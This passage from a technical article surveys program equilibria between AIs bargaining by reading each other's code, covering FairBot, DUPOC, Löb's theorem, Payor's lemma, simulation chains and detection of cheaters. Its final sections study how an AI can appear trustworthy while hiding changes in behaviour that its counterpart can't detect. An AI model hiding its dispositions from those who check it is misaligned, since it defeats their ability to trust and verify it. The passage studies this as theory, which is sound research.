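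The two sides don't need identical rules, though. Critch and colleagues describe a third program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This condition, A → B, is one half of S. Two CIMCICs cooperate, and so do a CIMCIC and a DUPOC. The same argument covers an AI that looks for a proof of S and faces a FairBot. If it were provable that both pay, then S and A would also be provable. That would meet both AIs' conditions, so they would pay. By Löb's theorem, it follows that they do pay. The argument works whenever a proof that both sides pay would satisfy each side's rule.

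### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a shorter route in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It rests on a lemma by James Payor: if a system proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P. The whole proof is:

1. P → (□P → P), which is true whatever P says.
2. □P → □(□P → P), because anything that follows from P by a provable step is provable if P is.
3. □(□P → P) → P, the assumption.
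4. □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. P, from lines 3 and 5.

A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* reached the same result by reading "provable" as "true in every world reachable from this one". Suppose P fails in some world. By the assumption, □(□P → P) fails there too, so there is a second world, reachable from the first, where □P holds and P fails. Since P fails in the second world, the same reasoning gives a third world, reachable from the second, where P also fails. This contradicts □P in the second world.

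To use the lemma, the AIs need a different rule. Let P be "everyone pays". Each AI pays if it can prove □P → P, which means that if P is provable, then everyone pays. Together, the programs guarantee □(□P → P) → P, and the lemma gives P. Critch presents the case of three agents, but the argument works for any number. By his count, the proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that establishes Löb's theorem first. It also avoids the artificial sentence Ψ, because the statement about everyone paying already has the structure the proof needs.

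A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a forum post from 2025, compares the rule to an assurance contract, in which each signer pays toward a project only if enough other people sign. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) goes further. Its neatest version for two agents gives them different rules. The unaligned AI, say, pays (B) if it can prove that the aligned AI pays (A). The aligned AI pays if it can prove □A → B, which means "if it is provable that I pay, the other side pays". The unaligned AI's program makes this true by definition, so the aligned AI finds a proof at once and pays. The unaligned AI can prove that it does, so it pays too. An earlier version used A → B instead, but Payor rejected it because it fails if the aligned AI might pay for reasons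 that the other side can't prove.

It is less clear how far these constructions avoid Löb's theorem. After writing them down, Payor noticed that their central mechanism resembles it. He later added that he thinks they are better founded, though he couldn't yet explain why. The theorem is certainly needed to show that an AI with Critch's rule is safe from cheats. Such an AI cooperates once it has proved □P → P, which doesn't obviously mean that everyone else will cooperate. But by Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P. The lemma therefore shortens the proof that honest AIs cooperate, though the assurance against dishonest ones still depends on Löb's theorem.

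### Opponents that never pay

That assurance also depends on the proof system being sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A FairBot pays only if it has proved that its opponent pays, so if its proof system is sound, the opponent does pay. An AI that looks for S is just as safe. If it pays, it has proved S, so A and S are both true, and therefore B is too. These arguments hold whatever the opponent's program is, so both kinds of AI are unexploitable.

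This also makes mutual payment an equilibrium. If a designer replaces either AI with one that never pays, the other AI stops paying too, so the designer gets only what that side could expect without a deal.

The simplest cheat is a program that always keeps everything. Readers of *AI cooperation in practice* called it the Defection Rock, and it caused a lot of confusion. This program makes B false, so S amounts to "the aligned AI doesn't pay". If the aligned AI found a proof of S, it would pay, and S would be false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the search fails and the AI keeps its share. Neither side then pays, so S is true, though unproved.

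One reader thought the aligned AI would notice that S is true and pay, contradicting itself. The answer in the thread was that the AI can't use the last paragraph's argument for S, because that argument assumes that the AI's own proof system is sound. People outside can assume this, but by Gödel's second theorem the AI can't prove it. S can be proved without that assumption, by checking every proof up to the limit and confirming that none of them proves S, but the resulting proof is longer than the limit. In 2017 cousin_it wrote that S "simply becomes unprovable" if one side cheats, and he was right in the sense that S has no proof within the limit. The AI would face a contradiction only if its rule were to pay exactly when S is true, because against the Rock it would then have to pay if and only if it didn't.

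Another reader proposed adding a line that makes a program pay if it finishes searching without finding a proof. The reader reasoned that if two of these programs both reach that point, both are about to refuse, so they will act alike after all. But cousin_it replied that a program with this line always pays, whether or not it finds a proof, so anyone can take advantage of it.

### Opponents that always pay

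Against an opponent that always pays, a FairBot quickly proves that the opponent will pay, and pays in return. The AI that looks for a proof of S also pays, but the argument is less direct. Since B is true, S is equivalent to A, so this AI pays if it can prove that it pays. This is the first and easier puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice*, about a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. A proof that the AI pays would make it pay, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that it pays.

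Under the 60/40 deal, the aligned AI in both cases gains nothing by giving away 60% of its universe, since the maximiser would have handed over its 40% anyway. Barasz and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to answer the feeling that taking advantage of such a generous opponent is wrong. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it won't, whatever the host does. Formally, the virus is an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

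Their alternative is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two things are provable:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

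The second test needs a stronger proof system than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If PrudentBot ran both tests in Peano arithmetic, two PrudentBots would no longer cooperate with each other.

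Barasz and colleagues prove a limit on programs that decide purely by what they can prove about their opponent's actions. If such a program doesn't consider how its opponent would treat a third program, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. This is because once FairBot's cooperation is provable, the program can't tell the two apart. To cooperate with FairBot but not with the unconditional cooperator, it has to consider how each would treat a third program.

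No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular choice. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally. Another of their examples, JustBot, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot seems equivalent to FairBot, but an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code will exploit it. An AI should therefore demand a proof about how the opponent treats the AI itself, rather than how it treats some well-behaved substitute.

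### From a forum puzzle to modal agents

According to the 2017 comment, Rolf Nelson came up with "AI deterrence" in 2007, cousin_it came up with the proof-based mechanism in 2010, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, then developed it under the name "modal combat".

The 2010 post aimed to formalise Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating exactly when you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, forum members knew how to make this work only between copies of the same program, by using symmetry. cousin_it had been studying the relevant logic for four days when he posted the two puzzles, and he warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete.

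In 2012 cousin_it posted part of a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, which tries to define the whole family of programs that can cooperate in this way. A program belongs if it never cooperates with one that defects against it, and if a short proof shows that it will cooperate with any program once it has proved that the two will act alike. Any two members cooperate and are in equilibrium, even if they use different coding styles, search limits or proof systems. The argument needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which cousin_it had stated but not yet proved, and readers found gaps in his estimates of proof length. Critch (2016) later proved a bounded version.

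Barasz and colleagues developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. They credit the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. They contributed a general theory of *modal agents*, programs that decide solely by what they can prove about the opponent's actions towards them and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because a modal agent treats any two opponents the same if they provably behave alike, even if their source code differs. In the idealised setting without limits on proof length, an algorithm can work out how any two modal agents will act towards each other, and two of the researchers implemented it.

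More recently, Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory for limited searches in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be, they include that dependence in the checked theorem. This is a useful safeguard because the field's first proof came with a warning from its author, and most computer scientists guess the field's main result wrongly.

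### What the proof takes for granted

First, each AI must have the other's exact code. The proofs apply only to the programs that the AIs have read, so they don't establish what a different program would do if it ran instead. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. The code must also be clear enough to reason about. A FairBot won't cooperate with an unaligned AI whose code is too convoluted for anyone to prove that it would cooperate, even if it would.

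The AIs must also mean the same deal by "pays". They can look for proofs of different sentences, as CIMCIC and DUPOC do, but A and B must refer to the same division. Suppose the aligned AI will give 60% in return for 40%, while the maximiser will give 30% in return for 70%. The aligned AI looks for a proof that the maximiser would give 40%, and the maximiser looks for a proof that the aligned AI would give 70%. Both statements are false, so neither AI finds a proof and each keeps everything, although either deal would have been better for both than none.

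The argument also assumes that the AIs reason by proof and not by weighing evidence. Their actions can still be partly random. Critch and colleagues consider two programs that each cooperate with probability *q* if they can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is at least 0.5 and the programs search long enough for a proof, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%. But each program still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Löb's theorem has no obvious counterpart for agents that are confident of a claim but haven't proved it. Such an agent can be nearly certain that its opinion about P is accurate and still think P very unlikely, so trusting its own beliefs no longer leads it to P. The post suggests that Payor's lemma may adapt better, but doesn't work out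 how an agent would use it to choose between actions.

Finally, the AIs' proof systems must have enough sound logic in common, but they don't need to be identical. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate if their systems share a suitable common core, even if the systems contradict each other elsewhere. In their example, one FairBot uses PA+1, and the other uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. More demanding programs place stricter requirements on the proof systems, as PrudentBot's second test shows, and *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns that a small difference in the strength of two systems can determine whether the AIs cooperate.

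*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) invokes soundness to get from "the system proves that both FairBots cooperate" to "both cooperate". That step doesn't strictly need soundness, because a FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent will, and here there is one. Soundness matters when the opponent will actually defect. In the idealised setting without limits, an opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1 will always defect. But a FairBot whose system includes the false axiom that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1 will "prove" that this opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate and be exploited. An AI can't rule out this mistake by proving that its own system is sound, because Gödel's theorem prevents such a proof. Its designers have to choose a system they have good reason to trust before the AI starts looking for proofs.

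## Limits on computing power

No real program can follow FairBot's original rule, which sets no limit on proof length. If no proof exists, the search never ends, and no general method can tell in advance whether one exists. A real AI can instead search for proofs up to some fixed length, or run the other AI's program to see what it does.

### A proof short enough to find

DUPOC(*k*) is FairBot with a proof limit of *k* characters. If *k* is tiny, two copies defect, because no proof fits. It isn't obvious that a larger *k* would help. For FairBot without a limit, Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of mutual cooperation. But DUPOC's code includes *k*, so raising *k* changes the program the proof is about. The proof might grow as fast as the limit and never fit.

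Critch ruled this out in 2016 with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and published a journal version in 2019. Let P(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let f(*k*) be a proof limit that depends on *k*. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every *k*,

if P(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then P(*k*) is true.

Then there is a threshold above which the system proves P(*k*) for every *k*.

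The theorem requires f(*k*) to grow with *k*, but it can grow very slowly. A single argument covers all values of *k*, so its length is fixed, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*, of which a billion has only ten. The argument also involves proofs that other proofs exist, and these can be longer than the proofs they describe. Critch expects this increase in length to be roughly proportional in practical systems. If so, f(*k*) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the number of digits in *k*.

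Critch and colleagues also assume proportional growth. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a bound for one specific system, where showing that a proof of length *ℓ* exists may take on the order of *ℓ*¹⁶ characters. This growth is much faster than proportional but still slow enough, because even a high power of the number of digits in *k* is eventually much smaller than *k*.

For DUPOC, the limit f(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster than the theorem requires. Let P(*k*) be the statement "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*)". If P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so P(*k*) is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code for every *k*. The theorem therefore implies that two copies of DUPOC cooperate once *k* is above the threshold.

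Duclaux and colleagues show that the threshold exists but don't compute it, and Critch and colleagues list a general method for tracking such proof lengths as an open problem. So designers can give an AI a high proof limit, but they can't yet show that it exceeds the threshold.

The two AIs don't need the same limit or the same code. However, if one has a limit of a million characters and the other's limit is a number with two million digits, the first AI can't write down the other's limit within its own, let alone prove anything about a program that contains it. Critch solves this by letting each program extend its search by an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. A program's code must include its limit, so a limit that takes more characters to write makes the code longer and gives the opponent a larger allowance. If proofs grow only proportionally, an allowance of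 seven times the square of the length of the opponent's code is enough. Any two programs that accept proofs of cooperation on these terms will cooperate if both their limits are high enough.

### When the cautious program does better

CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If its proof system is sound, it defects only against opponents that defect against it. But a low limit on proof length leaves CUPOD open to exploitation, a risk that DUPOC doesn't have. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program will defect. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. When DUPOC's limit is too low, it makes the opposite mistake and defects against a partner that would have cooperated.

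Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two programs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. A symmetry argument supports the conjecture but has a gap. The programs are the same except that cooperation and defection are exchanged, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging the actions in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so one statement might be easier to prove than its mirror image.

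Duclaux and colleagues, who call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot, repaired the argument by constructing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. If both programs have the same limit, the argument runs as follows:

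1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects.
2. Exchanging the two actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
4. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

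This result holds for every limit, but only for proof systems with the same symmetry. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1. So in the bargain, an AI that pays unless it can prove that the other would refuse can lose out to an AI that isn't designed to cheat and would have paid a more cautious partner.

Another program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. This corrects Critch and colleagues, who set an exercise on how DIMCID treats an unconditional cooperator and gave the answer as cooperation.

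DIMCID defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you defect." In logic, this statement is automatically true when DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement that makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects whatever its opponent does. An aligned AI with this precaution would refuse every bargain, even with a partner certain to keep its side.

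### Proving that a search will fail

Two DUPOCs cooperate because their searches succeed. The outcome is harder to predict when one program's choice depends on another program's search failing. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. But DUPOC(*k*) will cooperate only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to *k* characters fails.

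Every bounded proof search that fails has a failure certificate, which is a proof that the search fails. One such certificate checks every text of up to *k* characters and confirms that none is the proof being sought, but it would be vastly longer than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that a certificate of at most *k* characters doesn't always exist. Their example is a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding the proof would make the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails and AntiBot defects. A failure certificate of at most *k* characters can't exist, because it would prove that AntiBot defects and the search would have found it.

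Nobody knows in general how much longer than the search a certificate has to be. The answer depends on an open problem in logic, which asks for the length of the shortest proof that a system contains no contradiction provable in *n* characters or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this length is at least some fixed positive power of *n*, but nobody knows whether about *n* characters are enough. When there is no limit on proof length, a program can get around the corresponding difficulty by using a stronger proof system, as PrudentBot does with PA+1. A program with a limit needs a larger limit instead, which can help only one of two AIs because they can't each have a larger limit than the other.

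The problem affects PrudentBot because it requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A DUPOC or another PrudentBot would defect against that program, but only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues confirm that a PrudentBot with a proof limit can exist, which Critch and colleagues had left open. However, if the certificates are too long, this PrudentBot defects against both DUPOC and its own copies. An aligned AI that won't cooperate with AIs that cooperate unconditionally might therefore be unable to make a deal with AIs that reason as it does. DUPOC would cooperate with unconditional cooperators, but it also cooperates with its own copies whatever the answer to the open problem.

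Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the open problem. They tested how its answer affects simulated populations of eight programs, where programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation when they assumed that certificates don't fit within the limit. When they assumed that certificates do fit, 959 reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation. If certificates fit, two more pairs of programs cooperate, but DUPOC's payoff in those pairs falls from 3 to 2, which may be why it spreads less reliably.

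### Predicting programs without running them

None of these results about proof searches came from running the searches. Critch and colleagues define DUPOC so that it tries texts in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of 1,000 characters each, which is too many to search even for a proof that fits on one page. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do and use Lean to check the proofs.

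Their Lean code runs to about 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of them prove one step of the limited version of Löb's theorem, that the system can verify its own proofs using bounded resources. The researchers designed the definitions and stated the theorems, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof, so their validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. But Lean can't check whether the definitions correctly describe the programs and the proof system. A person has to check that by reading ten definitions, which are a small part of the code.

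A practical DUPOC wouldn't search alphabetically, and Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem holds whatever order the program tries the proofs in. If both programs start with the known proof of mutual cooperation, they find it in a fraction of a second. However, the proof has to fit the opponent's code, so a program that can recognise many different designs must search more. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs to mutual cooperation using the search methods of existing proof software, but leave building them as an open problem.

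### Running the other program instead

Even a well-organised search may find nothing if the opponent's code is hard to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example. A program can still simulate such an opponent by running its code, but two programs that simulate each other need some way to stop.

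In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on, but each level has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chain is 1/ε programs long on average, or ten when ε = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty even though each cooperates outright only with probability ε.

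To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability *q* instead. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In the standard payoff table, the other side's cooperation is worth 3 to a player and its own cooperation costs it 1. So the player who switched earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

A constant defector has *q* = 0 and earns 3ε, while a cooperator has *q* = 1 and earns 2. If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with *q*, so full cooperation is best. At 2/3 the player is indifferent. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the same bound for a slightly different table.

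In general, ε has to be below 1 minus the ratio of what an AI loses by cooperating to what it gains from the other side's cooperation. In the 60/40 deal with a fair coin, the maximiser loses 0.2 of a universe on average by sharing and gains 0.3 from the aligned AI's sharing. The aligned AI therefore has to use an ε below 1/3, or the maximiser does better by keeping everything.

Unlike DUPOC, Oesterheld's program is exploitable. It cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, and so loses ε points on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.01, the average loss is only 0.01 points, but two copies need about 100 levels on average. The chain stops as long as one of the two programs has an ε above zero, so one side can take on the whole risk of exploitation.

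### What simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's method can fail to halt with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This average is greater than one when ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply forever. Even with two players, the method supports fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, because each program receives only the opponent's latest simulated move.

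Cooper and colleagues solve the first problem by having each program choose its depth at random. The program reads a sequence of random numbers until one is below ε, and its depth is how many numbers came before that one. At depth zero it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at every smaller depth, giving them the same random sequence with the first few numbers removed. Each simulation therefore has fewer levels left, and the process ends with probability 1. The program treats the results like earlier rounds of a repeated game, so it can punish a player who defected in them.

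Although the programs end with probability 1, their average running time is infinite if ε is small, because the number of simulations at least doubles with each extra level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the average time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs share a source of random numbers, the method can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. Without shared random numbers, it can't always do so. In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can defect and take 14, leaving the cooperators with nothing, but the other two can limit everyone to 9 if they both hire a lawyer.

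The first pirate gains by submitting a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Each of the others then sees constant defection with probability 3/4 and no defection with probability 1/4. What they see is independent of what the first pirate actually does, and they can't coordinate their response without shared random numbers. However they respond when they see a defection, the first pirate averages at least 10.65. Cooper and colleagues also show that no other simulation-based method without shared random numbers can sustain everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Exactly what such methods can sustain is still an open question.

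The bargain avoids this difficulty. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared random numbers aren't necessary if each player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player's action. The programs can then sustain any payoffs the players could get by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the bargain, each AI's decision affects only the branch it controls, so humanity's average payoff is the sum of one term for the aligned AI's branch and one for the maximiser's. This holds whether or not humanity has diminishing returns within a branch. It would fail only if the value of resources in one branch depended on what happened in the other.

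### When one AI proves and the other simulates

The two AIs might come from designers who chose different methods. Oesterheld shows that they can still cooperate. Let A stand for "DUPOC cooperates" and B for "the simulating program cooperates". Then:

1. A → B, because the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
2. □B → A, because DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that the other program does.
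3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B, by Löb's theorem. Since B is provable, DUPOC cooperates too.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The simulating program's code makes that implication true, so CIMCIC can prove it directly, and the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The original PrudentBot defects against the simulating program, because the simulating program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes PrudentBot's test so that its partner only has to defect against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with a simulating program whose ε is 0.05 or less. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

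These results ignore limits on proof search. Oesterheld argues that this matters little for DUPOC but more for PrudentBot. A limited PrudentBot should find it easier to cooperate with the simulating program than with another PrudentBot. The simulating program defects against a constant defector because it runs that program and copies the result, so PrudentBot can prove this defection without having to prove that a proof search fails.

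However, the simulating program has to run DUPOC, including its whole proof search, whereas DUPOC can reason about the simulating program without running it. If DUPOC tries proofs in alphabetical order, the simulation won't finish in any realistic time. Cooperation therefore depends on DUPOC being fast as well as trustworthy.

### Reasoning about an AI that nobody built

In Alice's case, the other AI, the maximiser, is only a file. An aligned AI that relies on proofs never has to run it or repeat its search for a proof, since it only needs to prove how that search would have ended. But if the maximiser's code sets too low a limit on the search, the maximiser would have found no proof and kept everything. No amount of computing power would then let the aligned AI prove that the maximiser would have shared anything.

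Two running AIs could make the search easier by sending each other proofs of what they will do, since checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. An AI that exists only as a file can't send a proof, but Alice could store a suitable one with each program before tossing the coin. If she doesn't, and the aligned AI's search fails, the aligned AI keeps the whole universe. It hasn't been exploited, but both sides have lost the benefit of the deal.

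With simulation, the aligned AI has to run the maximiser at least long enough to learn its decision, and would have to keep it contained. If each AI takes a day of computing to decide and ε is 0.01, the whole chain of simulations takes about 100 days on average. The aligned AI would also have to honour the deal with probability ε even if the maximiser would have kept everything. With the 60/40 deal, a fair coin and the square root, an ε of 0.01 lowers humanity's average only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.498.

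Oesterheld argued in 2019 that simulation is more efficient than proof. Critch and colleagues disagree, because a simulation has to work through the chain of programs predicting each other one level at a time, while a program that uses proofs can start by trying to prove a statement that would settle the whole chain.

Simulation also requires the right inputs. In a program game, each program receives only the other's code, so the aligned AI can give the simulated maximiser the same input as the real one. But a maximiser that had really gained control would also have seen the coin land tails, and perhaps years of history after that. If these observations could change its decision, the aligned AI would have to simulate them too. Each simulation covers only one possible history, whereas a proof can cover every possible history if the maximiser's code makes its decision depend only on the two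 programs.

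## Seeing only part of the other program

An AI may know much less about its counterpart than its exact code. Duclaux and colleagues mention AI models that outsiders can query without seeing the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They also mention agents that know little about each other except that they belong to the same family of models. Alice's aligned AI would have a similar problem if it couldn't read half of the maximiser's file. It could still estimate whether the maximiser would have shared, but the estimate could be wrong.

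### How often a program has to catch a cheater

Call a program honest if it cooperates unless it suspects that its opponent is a cheater, meaning a program that always defects. Suppose an honest program detects a real cheater with probability *d* and wrongly suspects another honest program with probability *f*. With the standard payoffs, two honest programs each cooperate with probability 1 − *f*, so each player averages 2(1 − *f*). A player who switches to a cheater gets 3 whenever the cheating goes undetected, and so averages 3(1 − *d*). Cooperation is therefore stable if

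2(1 − *f*) ≥ 3(1 − *d*).

If honest programs never suspect each other (*f* = 0), they need to catch only one cheater in three. If *f* is 0.1, *d* must be at least 0.4. Detection can be fairly poor, but it has to distinguish cheaters from honest programs, because the condition fails for every *d* below 1 if a program suspects both equally often.

The 60/40 deal is more demanding. With a fair coin, the maximiser loses two thirds as much by sharing as it gains from the aligned AI's sharing. Even without false suspicion, the aligned AI must have at least a two-thirds chance of detecting a maximiser that would keep everything. Humanity, with square-root value, loses about 0.18 by sharing and gains about 0.32 from the maximiser's sharing, so the maximiser needs at least a 58% chance of detecting an aligned AI that would cheat. If *f* is 0.1, the required chances rise to 70% and 62%.

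A program that defects only occasionally is harder to detect. With the standard payoffs and no false suspicion, a program that defects with probability *q* gains *q* on average but loses three times the probability that its opponent detects it. To deter it, the opponent must therefore detect it with probability at least *q*/3. For example, deterring a program that defects 30% of the time requires at least a 10% chance of detection. If a test reliably exposes outright defection but misses occasional defection, a program does better by defecting occasionally.

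The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement*. He held that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition because people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see what they are disposed to do. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) added the possibility of accidental exploitation and examined how translucent people would have to be for the argument to work. He still found the argument defective, and suggested that it may apply only to one person entering a population that follows simple rules instead of choosing rationally.

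The inequality above partly meets this objection, since it lets both players choose and shows that neither gains by cheating if the other is honest. But it doesn't show that a player should be honest when it expects to meet cheaters. An honest program loses 1 whenever it fails to detect a cheater. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, honesty beats cheating only if at least 62.5% of possible opponents are honest. Raising *d* to 0.9 lowers that threshold to about 6%. If everyone else cheats, cheating is the best reply no matter how good the detection is.

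### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues replace the single chance of detection with a general model. The players choose from a fixed list of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list, and it depends on the program the opponent submitted. If every opponent produces the same belief, the programs learn nothing about each other and the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the actual program, the model becomes a program game with fully visible code.

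DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so it needs a new rule when it can't identify the opponent's program. In the model, it considers each candidate program separately, as if certain of facing it, and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set caution level. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70% to another DUPOC, 20% to a program that always cooperates and 10% to one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 90%, and it cooperates if the caution level is 80% but defects if it is 95%.

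This version of DUPOC can now be exploited. If the opponent in the example is the constant defector, DUPOC cooperates at caution 0.8 and gets −1. Its proofs are still correct, but they concern candidates it isn't facing. They also show what each candidate would do if it were certain of facing DUPOC. The real opponent also has only a belief about which program it faces, so it might refuse to cooperate where a fully informed opponent would.

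### Changes the other side can't see

Parfit (2001), discussing Gauthier's view, observed that it would be best to appear trustworthy while actually remaining prudent. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if people are too translucent to deceive each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove a corresponding result for programs.

An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that leaves what its opponent can observe unchanged. A player has undetectable deviations, in the theorem's sense, if this is always possible: whatever program it might submit, whatever belief that program might receive and whatever action the player wants, some other program takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes in equilibrium are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. It covers equilibria in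 which neither player picks its program or action at random. The proof is short:

1. Take any equilibrium between two programs. Let *a* be player 1's action in it and *b* player 2's.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best action in the ordinary game if player 2 does *b*.
3. Player 1 could submit a program that does *x* and looks the same as its present one.
4. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still do *b*.
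5. Player 1 can't gain by switching in an equilibrium, so *a* must already be as good against *b* as *x* is.
6. The same argument applies to player 2, so *a* and *b* are best replies to each other. That makes them an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Two programs that always play an ordinary equilibrium remain in equilibrium whatever the signals reveal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

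Steps 1 to 5 rely only on player 1's ability to change its program without player 2 seeing the change. Player 1 therefore defects in every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma even if player 2 lacks this ability. Player 2 then defects too, because it can guarantee itself at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects. So the bargain fails if one AI can hide what it would do, even if the other's code is completely visible.

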